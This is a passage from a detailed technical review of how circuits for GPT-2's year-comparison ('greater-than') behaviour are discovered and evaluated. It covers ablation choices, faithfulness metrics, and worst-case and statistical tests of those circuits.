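Speed is a reason to prefer the gradient methods. On 200 "Mary" and "John" sentences, Bhaskar and colleagues measured 21 seconds for EAP, 46 minutes for Edge Pruning and more than five hours for ACDC. EAP-IG with five steps should take about five times as long as EAP. But EAP's circuits were by far the worst, with a KL divergence of 3.47 against 0.25 for Edge Pruning at the same size. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also reports that EAP circuits for these sentences had faithfulness near or below zero, even when they included 5% of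 the edges.

Later work has tried to combine speed with accuracy. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) uses EAP to discard edges before Edge Pruning starts, which makes the search at least 46% faster but slightly lowers faithfulness. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trains masks over nodes and finishes in under six minutes, compared with about 50 for Edge Pruning. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) keeps the usual scores but uses them to select edges more carefully, which mostly improves on the greedy procedure. The hybrid method and the new selection procedure have results on the "Mary" and "John" sentences but not on year spans.

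The closest thing to a recent comparison on year spans is between EAP-IG and EAP-GP, a newer variant that replaces the straight path between the two inputs with one that follows the gradients. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares them by the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. EAP-IG did better by 0.10 in a standard model and by 0.56 in one trained to resist adversarial inputs. Building connected circuits with the greedy procedure barely changed these margins.

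EAP-IG is a common default. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it on four models and follows Hanna and colleagues' rule of choosing the smallest circuit that is at least 85% faithful. The six stable algorithms in the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) include EAP-IG, EAP-GP, ACDC and IBCircuit, but not Edge Pruning.

Searches that use KL divergence also have a numerical problem. Most edges hardly affect the output, so scoring them means comparing two nearly identical distributions, and rounding errors can be larger than the divergence itself. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, found that such errors affected 19% to 59% of the edge scores in their circuit tests on GPT-2 models. These errors matter most for tiny scores, so they probably change the order of the unimportant edges much more than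 the selection of the top few.

Newer results for "greater-than" may also concern a different behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tests EAP-IG on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1799 to the year" and counts 1800 as right and 1840 as wrong. Both years are later than 1799, so a circuit can pass this test by predicting the next year, without making later years in general more likely.

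## How the choice of ablation changes the score (2024 to 2026)

The automated searches tested their year-span circuits with different corrupted inputs, and that choice can affect a circuit's score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, checked three published circuits and found that small changes to the ablation could change their scores substantially. The year-span circuit was not one of the three, though the paper classifies the 2023 test of that circuit. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared several kinds of ablation on greater-than prompts.

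### Six choices behind one percentage

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test by six choices.

| Choice | Main options | The 2023 year-span test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity of the graph | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads and MLPs |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or a value from another input | Values from the 01-input |
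| Token positions | All, or only specific ones | All |
| Direction | Remove the true signal from a normal run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Remove |
| Set to change | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

A comparison of seven earlier studies showed that no two had made the same six choices. A single choice can decide the result. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models with at least 410 million parameters, accuracy was 35% to 90% after zero ablation of source components, but at most 0.5% after zero ablation of edges.

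The last two choices together determine what counts as a good result. Removing the true signal from everything outside the circuit should leave performance intact, as it largely did in the main 2023 test. Removing it from the circuit should destroy performance, as Hanna and colleagues found in their reversed test. If researchers instead start from the corrupted sentence, inserting true activations into the circuit should restore performance, while inserting them everywhere else should not.

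For a circuit made of edges, restoring performance is an easier test to pass than keeping it. MLP 10's activation on the true sentence depends on everything MLP 10 received in that run, including information from edges outside the circuit. When this activation is inserted into a corrupted run, those outside edges can therefore contribute to the restored performance.

### Scores for the "Mary" and "John" circuit

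The most detailed case study by Miller and colleagues examines the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for sentences about Mary and John, rather than the greater-than circuit. Its published score was 87% of the model's logit difference. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads at specific token positions, using averages over sentences that contain three unrelated names.

Miller and colleagues got an average score close to 150% when they ablated edges instead of heads. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by its edges, but ablating only the heads outside it leaves in place many connections between the remaining heads that aren't part of the circuit. Since the score was higher without these extra connections, some of them must reduce the model's preference for the right name.

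Patching with values from one corrupted sentence gave lower scores than patching with averages, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name.

The score also depends on how many sentences are averaged. Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87% with averages over only about four sentences, and larger samples gave higher scores. They suggest that a small average still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers, whereas a large one mostly erases the names. Scores were also consistently higher for sentences that mention the giver first.

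Miller and colleagues think a circuit defined by edges should be tested by ablating edges, and one defined at certain token positions should be tested at those positions, which settles two of the six choices. By that standard, the score well above 100% is more relevant to Wang and colleagues' circuit than the 87%, and it suggests a worse match with the model. No similar rule decides between averages and patching. Under edge ablation, another of the three circuits, which completes Python documentation in a small attention-only model, did much better with averages than with patching.

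### Averaging over prompts

A score also depends on how one averages it across prompts. The following example uses two invented prompts, where $b$ is the full model's logit difference and $m$ is the circuit's.

| | Model ($b$) | Circuit ($m$) | $m/b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 3 | 150% |
| Average | 3 | 2.5 | 100% |

The two percentages average 100%, although the circuit is far off on both prompts. Dividing the average of $m$ by the average of $b$ gives 2.5/3, or 83%, which is lower because it gives more weight to the prompt where the model's own difference is larger. Neither figure shows how badly the circuit matches the model on each prompt.

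Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. When a reviewer questioned this, they answered that the order of operations makes no difference because averaging is linear. This holds for logit differences but not for ratios. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, the scores were substantially higher. Scores for individual prompts varied enormously, and a few exceeded 10,000%. Such scores arise easily when the model itself is nearly undecided. For example, if $b$ is 0.01 and $m$ is 1, the score is 10,000%.

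The 89% for the year-span circuit is also a ratio of averages. This is probably the better of the two calculations here, since the model's probability difference could be close to zero on some prompts with a late start year, but it allows the same cancellation between prompts. Measuring the gap between circuit and model on each prompt, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend, avoids both problems. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses the ratio of averages, with average ablation of everything outside the circuit.

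### An edge that only zero ablation requires

In a trained model, nobody knows the correct circuit in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a change in score reflects a flaw in the circuit or in the test. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. At each position in a string, one such model computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

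An attention head in the second layer receives the input both directly and through an MLP in the first layer. The model uses the direct edge only for the position of each character. Patching this edge with its value from another string, such as z, w, w, y, x, changes the characters but not the positions, so the output stays correct. Zero ablation removes the positions too, so the model can no longer do the task.

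The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching. Because the model's program is known exactly, the difference is about whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task, not about how the model works.

Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer for this model, but their three search methods relied on patching or approximations to patching. The methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues repeated the comparison with the patching circuit as the correct answer and changed the two node-based methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

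Low overlap with a reference circuit can thus come from using different ablations to find the two circuits, even when both are right. This may also affect the comparisons on year spans, because Hanna and colleagues found the reference circuit with the 01-input, and not every search used it.

### What the 01-input leaves out

The sentence form, the century and the noun in a year-span prompt play the same role as the positions in the compiled model. They are the same in the true sentence and the 01-input, so patching never removes them.

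GPT-2's attention heads can't attend to later tokens, so the activations at every position before YY are identical in the two runs. "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" has twelve tokens, and seven of them come before "32". Patching an activation at any of those seven positions replaces it with an identical one. At the other five positions, the activations differ only because the start years differ.

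A year-span circuit can therefore get a high score without explaining why GPT-2 continues with a two-digit number, how it uses the century, or how it adjusts the length of the span to a noun such as "siege" or "dynasty".

The same may be true of how the heads find YY. If they look for the token that followed the earlier "17", they can find it equally well in both sentences. This would help explain why the circuit lost only 15% of its performance when Hanna and colleagues gave the heads' queries and keys the 01-input, and why the version by Conmy and colleagues did well without most of the early connections to the queries. Those connections might still be essential for finding the start year, but a test with the 01-input would mostly fail to detect this.

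Other replacement values keep different parts of the sentence.

| Replacement value | Sentence form | Century and noun | Start year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Average over year-span prompts | Kept | Averaged | Averaged |
| Another year-span prompt, chosen at random | Kept | Those of the other prompt | That of the other prompt |
| 01-input | Kept | Kept | 01 |

Under zero ablation, the circuit would have to provide all the information from the sentence that the prediction depends on, and would presumably need many more components. Under mean ablation, the averaged activations would still provide the sentence form, but the circuit would have to provide information about the century and noun wherever they affect the answer.

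### Optimal ablation

Ablation can insert wrong information as well as remove information. Miller and colleagues saw this in the third circuit they tested, which recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. When they ablated the entire model with averages, its accuracy was 33%, the same as guessing. When they instead patched it all with values from a player of another sport, accuracy was 0%, because the model named the other sport.

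Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Suppose a model relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If that component's information is deleted, the model should give each answer a probability of 50%, and its KL divergence from the original would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. If the component instead receives its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the divergence is infinite. Only the divergence under deletion measures how much the component's information mattered.

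The 01-input also causes spoofing. The reversed test showed that it pushes the model towards years that are too early, although Li and Janson call it neutral.

Their alternative, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_A(x,a)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output for prompt $x$, and $M_A(x,a)$ is its output when component $A$ produces the constant $a$. Gradient descent finds $a$, starting from the component's average output. In their circuit tests, Li and Janson use one constant per component for every prompt and every token position except the first. The constant therefore carries no information about the particular sentence, though it can still reflect what all the sentences have in common.

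No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the optimal constant. Zero and the average are constants, so they can at best equal it. Drawing a value at random gives the average loss of many constants, none of which has a lower loss than the optimal one. This argument doesn't cover the 01-input, because it passes on the prompt's century and noun.

For the greater-than task, Li and Janson used sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which differ slightly from the original template. They used their own mask-training method to search for a separate circuit under each ablation, and compared each one with random circuits of 200 to 300 edges. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model.

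| Replacement value | Optimised circuit | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.033 | 1.010 |
| Another prompt, chosen at random | 0.056 | 2.109 |
| 01-input | 0.021 | 1.785 |
| Optimal constant, after brief training | 0.029 | 0.900 |

The optimal constants don't perform best here, but Li and Janson trained them for only 200 batches to save computation. They report that with the full 10,000 batches, optimal ablation gave by far the lowest loss of the four ablation methods.

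On greater-than, the highest loss for optimised circuits is less than three times the lowest. For the "Mary" and "John" sentences, it is about ten times the lowest. Li and Janson explain that the greater-than prompts all follow one template, so two prompts have the same words in nearly every position, whereas the "Mary" and "John" sentences differ in structure. Patching between prompts is therefore less disruptive for greater-than, so the extreme swings in Miller and colleagues' case study probably overstate the problem for year spans. The comparison is not exact, because each row has its own circuit and doesn't show how the score of one fixed circuit would change.

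Li and Janson also tested the hand-found circuit under all four ablations. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 42% lower than the hand-found circuit's. With the other three, circuits smaller than the hand-found one had losses 70% to 84% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation. They argue that the hand-found circuit came from careful study, so a test that puts it closer to the best possible is probably more accurate. But this assumes that the hand-found circuit is roughly right, which is what such a test is supposed to establish.

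Another worry is that fitting the constants could create the behaviour instead of revealing it. The random circuits help test this because they had fitted constants too, and their loss was still about thirty times that of the optimised circuit. Li and Janson found in a smaller sample that more training did little to improve the random circuits.

### Ablated components that cancel each other out

Even a very low loss doesn't show that the ablated components were unimportant. In the earlier example, where one head adds 2 and the other subtracts 2, ablating both leaves the score unchanged. A search over thousands of components can find many such combinations, and it will favour ablating them because that makes the circuit smaller.

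A commenter on Jacob Drori's 2026 post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* argues that, with enough nodes to set to zero or to their average, a search can produce almost any result with very few nodes left. The commenter had seen this problem while pruning large graphs built by parameter decomposition, a method that splits a model into simpler parts.

The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate, looking for the subset that raises the loss most. In the two-head example, the adversary would ablate only one head and change the score by 2. The adversary must use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in single prompts.

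Drori examined what pruning can create in two-layer models trained to have few nonzero weights, using a pruning method from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Pruning with zero ablation found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed a nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy: continuing sentences about women with "when" and sentences about men with "is". A circuit for the sensible version, which chooses between "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes.

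Drori had switched from averages to zeros because zeros gave smaller circuits, but later concluded that averages might have been more faithful. Another commenter had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* argues that averages lead to much more complete circuits than patching does. This is plausible for year spans, because the 01-input supplies much of the sentence without the circuit having to compute it.

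None of these experiments used GPT-2 or year spans, so they don't show that the year-span circuits contain such artefacts. The risk is greater for circuits found by automated searches that minimise the loss directly, such as Edge Pruning, than for the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found by hand. They added components because each had an effect of its own, and then examined what most of them did.

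### Stating the question along with the score

One reply is that the scores are fine as long as researchers say what they measured. A commenter on Miller and colleagues' online summary argued that a clear enough question has a correct ablation. For instance, researchers should use zero ablation if they want to find out how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. One of the authors agreed and said this was what they had meant by the ablation determining the task.

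*Circuit Condensation* (2026) follows this advice. It uses patching for all its circuits and limits its claims to that method, because two of its circuits for completing Python documentation drop to zero accuracy when averages are used instead. A third still reaches 92% with averages. But broader conclusions can hold across methods. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated the circuits for six other tasks with zeros and then with averages, and reached the same conclusions both times about how consistent and task-specific those circuits are.

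Read this way, the 2023 result is fairly narrow. GPT-2 keeps 89% of its preference for later years when everything outside the circuit processes the same sentence with a start year of 01. That is a good score for this test. A different score from zero ablation wouldn't contradict it, because zero ablation tests the circuit with the outputs of everything outside it set to zero.

An ablation method's name doesn't fully describe it. "Average ablation" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which texts were averaged, as a commenter pointed out to Miller and colleagues, who accepted the correction. An average over year-span prompts keeps the sentence form, while an average over ordinary web pages removes nearly as much as replacing activations with zeros. Even a complete description can't rule out that errors cancel between prompts or that effects cancel between ablated components. Checking for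 this requires other measurements, such as the error on each prompt and the effect of ablating only some of the components outside the circuit.

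## Worst-case and statistical tests of the circuit (2024)

The 2023 score of 89.5% compares two averages, so it could be high even if the circuit fails badly on some prompts. Two studies from 2024 applied stricter tests. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the model's. Shi and colleagues turned the usual criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests.

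### A million pairs of prompts

The first study covers the greater-than circuit, the "Mary" and "John" circuit, and the circuit for completing Python documentation. For each one, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and ran the circuit on all million combinations. They scored each pair by

$$D_{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output for prompt $x$, and $C(x,\tilde x)$ is the circuit's output when everything outside it carries values from the corrupted prompt $\tilde x$.

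Earlier tests paired each year-span prompt with the same sentence, changing only YY to 01. In these mixed pairs, the corrupted sentence still has a start year ending in 01, but it can have any noun and century. For example, a prompt about a dispute that began in 1694 might receive activations from a sentence about a voyage that began in 1101. An appendix repeats the test with matched pairs, as in the earlier studies.

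| Circuit | Mixed: mean | Mixed: 99th percentile | Mixed: maximum | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| "Mary" and "John" | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |

The greater-than circuit has the lowest divergence in every column, partly because of the task. When the answer is a name, the model usually puts most of its probability on one name, so a circuit that puts most of its probability on another gets a very high divergence. The greater-than task has many acceptable answers after 1732, so even a poor circuit's output is likely to partly match the model's.

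The circuit and the model still have the same top prediction in the ten worst mixed pairs for greater-than. Eight of the ten prompts are about the dispute of 1694, for which both predict 95, and two are about raids that began in 1788, for which both predict 89. The circuit's second and third choices are also valid, except in three pairs whose corrupted sentence is about a voyage that began in 1101, where its third choice is 50.

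The average performance of the "Mary" and "John" circuit hides especially poor results when the gift is a kiss or a necklace. This may be because components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found no comparable weakness in the greater-than circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites their study as evidence that circuits generalise poorly to adversarial examples, but this describes the other two circuits much better than greater-than.

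"Worst case" here means the worst pair in a random sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how far such a sample can be trusted. If 1,000 independent draws are sorted from lowest to highest, the 995th value can fall below the true 99th percentile only if at least 995 draws do, and each draw has a 99% chance of doing so. By the binomial distribution, the probability of this is about 7%, so the 995th value is an upper limit on the 99th percentile with a probability of about 93%. Because the million mixed pairs reuse the same prompts, the researchers cautiously count them as only 1,000 draws. The calculation sets limits on percentiles, not on the maximum, and applies only to prompts from the same template.

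### A scale for the divergences

According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, the worst pairs have a very late start year in the true prompt and a very early one in the corrupted prompt. Only five two-digit years come after 94, while 98 of them come after 01. When they grouped the pairs by start year, the circuit did best on early years and worst on late ones.

A simple calculation gives a scale for these numbers. Assume that the model always divides its probability equally among the valid years, and imagine a circuit that ignores YY and answers as if the start year were 01. At YY = 94, the model gives each of five years a probability of 1/5, and the circuit gives each of them 1/98. The divergence is

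$$5 \times \tfrac{1}{5}\,\ln\frac{1/5}{1/98} = \ln\frac{98}{5} \approx 3.0$$

In general it is $\ln\frac{98}{99-YY}$. This is nearly zero at YY = 02, reaches 4.6 at YY = 98, and averages about 1.0 over all 97 start years.

The measured mean of 2.09 is twice that average, but this does not show that the real circuit does worse than one that ignores the start year. The average assumes equal probabilities, which makes the imaginary circuit's divergence too low. Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2's probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start year. After 1732, the model therefore favours roughly 33 to 50, while a circuit that assumed 1701 would favour roughly 02 to 20. The two distributions would barely overlap, so the divergence would be much larger than the formula gives.

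The explanation for the worst pairs is also incomplete. It compares the model's output on the true sentence with its output on the corrupted one, so it describes a circuit that follows the corrupted year. But in the ten worst pairs, the circuit clearly uses the true year, since it predicts 95 after 94 and 89 after 88.

### Why the mean was so high

Most of the divergence comes from replacing the noun and century. YY changes to 01 in both versions of the test, but the mean divergence falls from 2.09 to 0.08 in the matched pairs, which keep the noun and century the same. The high mean is therefore weak evidence of how the circuit handles the start year.

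The mean of 2.09 is therefore compatible with the 2023 result of 89.5%, which came from matched pairs. The mean of 0.08 on matched pairs also agrees with the 0.078 that Conmy and colleagues measured. On a typical matched pair, the circuit gives the model's likely answers only slightly less probability than the model does.

Even on the same prompts, the two measures could differ, because the probability difference doesn't depend on how probability is divided among the later years. Suppose that after 1732 the model divided its probability evenly among the ten years from 33 to 42, and a circuit divided it evenly among all 67 years from 33 to 99. Both would have a perfect probability difference, but the KL divergence would be $\ln 6.7$, or about 1.9.

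uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixed pairs partly on the grounds that the extra information they remove isn't needed for the task. This is true if the task is only to choose a later year. However, KL divergence compares the whole output, and the noun and century can affect how long a span the model expects. A circuit that explains only the comparison of years has no reason to reproduce those effects.

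The losses reported for mixed pairs also don't fit the logits listed beside them. In one pair about the raids of 1788, the circuit's logits for 89 and 90 are 28.30 and 27.61, and the model's are 28.32 and 27.60. The circuit's third choice has a logit of 27.17. Even if every other two-digit year were as likely as that third choice, the divergence would be at most about 3, but the reported figure is 5.13. To reach that figure, the circuit would have to assign most of its probability to tokens that aren't years, or assign almost no probability to some of the years that the model favours.

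The "Mary" and "John" results have the same problem. One pair has a reported divergence of 13.35, although "Erica" is the first choice of both the circuit and the model. As the most likely of 50,257 tokens, "Erica" must have a probability of at least 1/50,257, so it can add no more than 10.8 to the divergence. Perhaps the losses and the logits come from different calculations. The matched results for greater-than show no such conflict, which is another reason to give them more weight.

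The ten worst matched pairs have start years of 1520, 1580 and 1680, so late years no longer dominate. For sanctions that began in 1520, the model's top choices are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid, but the model's are round numbers and the circuit's fall just after the start year. Since all ten start years are multiples of ten, GPT-2 may have learned that a round start year often goes with a round end year, partly through components outside the circuit. No experiment has tested this explanation.

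The circuit can also be more accurate than the model. For flights that began in 1680, the model's second choice is 80, which the task counts as wrong, while the circuit's top three choices are all later than 80.

### The equivalence test

Shi and colleagues test null hypotheses, which are statements that researchers assume to be true unless the data would be very unlikely under them. They reject a null hypothesis when the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true, is below 0.05. In their first three tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so rejecting it is evidence that the real circuit is not ideal.

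The equivalence test compares the circuit $C^*$ with the model $M$ on each prompt. If $s$ is the task score, here the probability difference, the gap between them on a prompt $x$ with start year $y$ is

$$\Delta(x,y) = s(C^*(x);y) - s(M(x);y)$$

The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to beat each other:

$$H_0:\ \left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac12\right| < \epsilon$$

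With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the circuit should win on 40% to 60% of prompts. The greater-than circuit won on only 7%, so it failed. The other circuits found in trained models also failed: the "Mary" and "John" circuit won on 24% of prompts, the Python circuit on 10%, and the induction circuit, which repeats earlier text, on 3%.

This test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the margin. A circuit that scored a hundredth of a point below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above and far below it equally often would pass. An exact copy of the model would never outscore it, so $P(\Delta > 0)$ would be zero and the copy would fail too. Shi and colleagues ran into this problem with two circuits compiled by Tracr, which match their models exactly. They say the test can't be applied to these circuits, although their summary table marks both as passing.

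The 7% means that the circuit falls short on most prompts, not just on a few difficult ones, which the averages alone do not show. The 01-input may help explain this. With that input, components outside the circuit that normally contribute some information about the start year push towards years that are too early, which would lower the score on almost every prompt.

### The independence test

If the circuit does all the work, the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without it. Shi and colleagues therefore gave the circuit's edges the 01-input and left all the other edges intact. Writing $\overline{C^*}$ for the model without the circuit, the null hypothesis is that its score is statistically independent of the full model's score:

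$$H_0:\ s(\overline{C^*}(X);Y) \perp s(M(X);Y)$$

The researchers measured the relationship between the two scores with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which can also detect nonlinear relationships. They then shuffled the model's scores among the prompts many times and counted how often this produced a stronger relationship. For greater-than it almost never did, giving a p-value of 0.000, so the circuit failed. The induction circuit passed with a p-value of 0.669.

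Shi and colleagues interpret a failure as evidence that removing the circuit leaves some task-relevant information in the model, but this doesn't follow for year spans. Suppose that, without the circuit, the model gave the same probabilities to the same years after every prompt. It would have no information about YY, but its score would still fall as YY rose, because fewer years would count as correct. If the full model's score also varies with YY, the two scores will be related. Comparing prompts with the same start year would avoid this problem.

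A low p-value also doesn't mean the relationship is strong, because with enough prompts even a very weak relationship becomes statistically significant. The HSIC value for greater-than is 0.000 to three decimal places.

### The minimality test

The third test looks for edges that the circuit doesn't need. The effect of removing edge $e$ from circuit $C$ is the average change in score,

$$\delta(e,C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(C(x),y) - s(C_{-e}(x),y)\big|$$

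where $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without that edge.

To decide what counts as a small effect, Shi and colleagues measured the effect of removing edges they assumed were unnecessary. They added a random path from input to output to the circuit, then removed one of the new edges. They repeated this 10,000 times for greater-than.

If $C^I$ is a circuit with such an added path and $e^I$ is one of its new edges, the null hypothesis for an edge $e^*$ of the original circuit is

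$$H_0:\ P\big(\delta(e^*,C^*) > \delta(e^I,C^I)\big) > 0.9$$

The null hypothesis is that removing the real edge has a larger effect than removing a random addition in more than 90% of comparisons. A circuit fails if the test rejects this hypothesis for even one edge. Because testing many edges would produce false alarms, the 0.05 threshold was divided by the number of edges tested.

The greater-than circuit failed this test as well. Shi and colleagues then removed edges cumulatively, starting with those whose removal had the smallest effect. They could remove about half of the edges without losing faithfulness, compared with about 20% for the "Mary" and "John" circuit.

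*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several grades of minimality. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it, though removing several together might not. It is subset-minimal if removing any combination of components breaks it, and cardinally minimal if it is the smallest circuit that works. A circuit that still works after losing even one edge meets none of these standards.

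### What the ticks mean

In the summary table, the greater-than circuit has a cross for all three tests. According to the caption, a tick means the test rejected the null hypothesis and a cross means it didn't. On that reading, the greater-than circuit would have passed all three tests, and the two compiled circuits, which have only ticks, would have failed them all.

The caption is the wrong way round. According to the text, the compiled circuits match the ideal, and a circuit passes the independence test if the null hypothesis is kept. Greater-than has a cross for that test, with a p-value of 0.000. The published conference version has the same caption. The results for the Python circuit are also inconsistent, since it passes the minimality test in the main text but not in the appendix. Neither problem changes the result for greater-than.

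### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also designed two more flexible tests, which compare the circuit with random ones. In both, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is unremarkable, so rejecting it counts in the circuit's favor. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the input to the output until it reached a chosen size.

For the sufficiency test, let $F(M,C)$ be the average squared difference between the scores of model and circuit, so lower values are better. The null hypothesis is that the real circuit is more faithful than a random circuit $C^r$ less than 90% of the time:

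$$H_0:\ P\big(F(M,C^*) < F(M,C^r)\big) < 0.9$$

With 100 random circuits, the circuit being tested has to beat at least 96 to pass. The greater-than circuit passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges.

A random circuit with 90% of the model's edges can do worse than the greater-than circuit, which has less than 1% of them, because the random circuit leaves out some vital edges. If every edge has the same chance of inclusion, it lacks about 26 of the greater-than circuit's 262 edges. Hanna and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2023, when they tried other circuits of a similar size and location. Those that shared no heads or no MLPs with the original performed very badly. Once at least one complete path was intact, each additional shared component improved the score, and shared MLPs improved it most.

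The partial necessity test measures the damage from removing the circuit. The null hypothesis is that this is worse than removing a random circuit no more than 90% of the time:

$$H_0:\ P\big(F(M,\overline{C^*}) > F(M,\overline{C^r})\big) \le 0.9$$

The greater-than circuit passed the tests against random circuits of the same size, whether their edges came from outside the greater-than circuit or from the whole model. Neither comparison is very demanding, because even a random set of 262 edges from the whole model would include only about two of the greater-than circuit's edges.

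When Shi and colleagues made the random circuits larger, they found that patching the entire model with the 01-input did less damage than patching only the greater-than circuit. This didn't happen with zero ablation. One possible reason is that a fully patched model is GPT-2 processing an ordinary sentence about 1701, whereas patching only the circuit creates a mixture that never occurs in normal use. Hanna and colleagues' figures suggest the opposite, with a probability difference of −0.37 when only the circuit received the 01-input and −0.46 for the fully corrupted prompts in their later study. The datasets and circuits differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

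Outperforming random circuits shows that the edges weren't chosen arbitrarily, but other circuits might do just as well. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly notes that rejecting the null hypothesis in its own statistical test doesn't establish minimality or uniqueness.

### Which edges the studies tested

Shi and colleagues tested the edge list by Conmy and colleagues, describing it as a simplification of the original circuit. Their graph of edge-removal results is also consistent with a circuit of about 262 edges. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso don't specify their edge list, but they probably used the same one. They took their data from Conmy and colleagues, their matched divergence is almost identical, and Garriga-Alonso co-wrote all three papers.

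This list differs from the 2023 circuit mainly in the input to the heads' queries. The 2023 circuit gives the queries entirely clean input, whereas the auto_circuit version of the list connects each query to every MLP in an earlier layer and connects those MLPs to each other. This adds 30 edges between MLPs and brings in MLPs 4 to 7, which are not among the 18 components of the extended 2023 circuit.

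The failure on minimality is therefore better evidence against the edge list than against the 2023 explanation. The half of the edges that Shi and colleagues could remove may well include those that Conmy and colleagues had to guess, but Shi and colleagues report only how many edges they removed, not which ones. The equivalence result is less likely to depend on the list, because the 2023 circuit also scored about nine points below the model on average.

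### Can an approximate explanation pass?

A circuit with less than 1% of the model's edges is bound to be an approximation, so it has no chance of passing this test of exact equivalence. The tolerance of 0.1 applies to how often the circuit outperforms the full model, not to the size of the gap, so a circuit that falls slightly but consistently short will fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their first three tests are strict, and say that passing any of them would be a notable achievement.

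How strict a test is also depends on the amount of data. The null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a test with few prompts may fail to reject it even when the circuit is poor. Shi and colleagues say they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

The objection is weaker against the minimality test, since an explanation can be approximate without including unnecessary edges. The 262-edge circuit's failure on this test is a real fault, and removing those edges would fix it.

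Worst-case tests can also be too strict if an adversary can choose different components to ablate on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives an example from theoretical models in which inactive circuits add a little noise that normally cancels out. The adversary could change the output by ablating only the circuits whose noise is negative, even if the explanation were correct. The million-pair test is much milder because it always ablates everything outside the circuit and takes the replacement values from ordinary sentences.

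A more useful equivalence test would set a limit on the size of the error. The null hypothesis could be that the circuit's score differs from the model's by more than a stated amount on a typical prompt, so the circuit would pass only with good evidence that the difference is smaller. In Conmy and colleagues' sample, the circuit's average score was 12 points below the model's, so it would fail a limit of 10 points on the average error but might pass one of 15.

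## Redescribing the MLPs with learned features (2024 to 2026)

The circuits in these tests treat each MLP as a single node. Such a graph can show that MLP 10 depends on the start year and makes later years more likely, but not how it does this. Dividing the MLP into neurons helped only partly, since a hundred or more neurons contribute to the comparison and Hanna and colleagues couldn't explain what activates each one.

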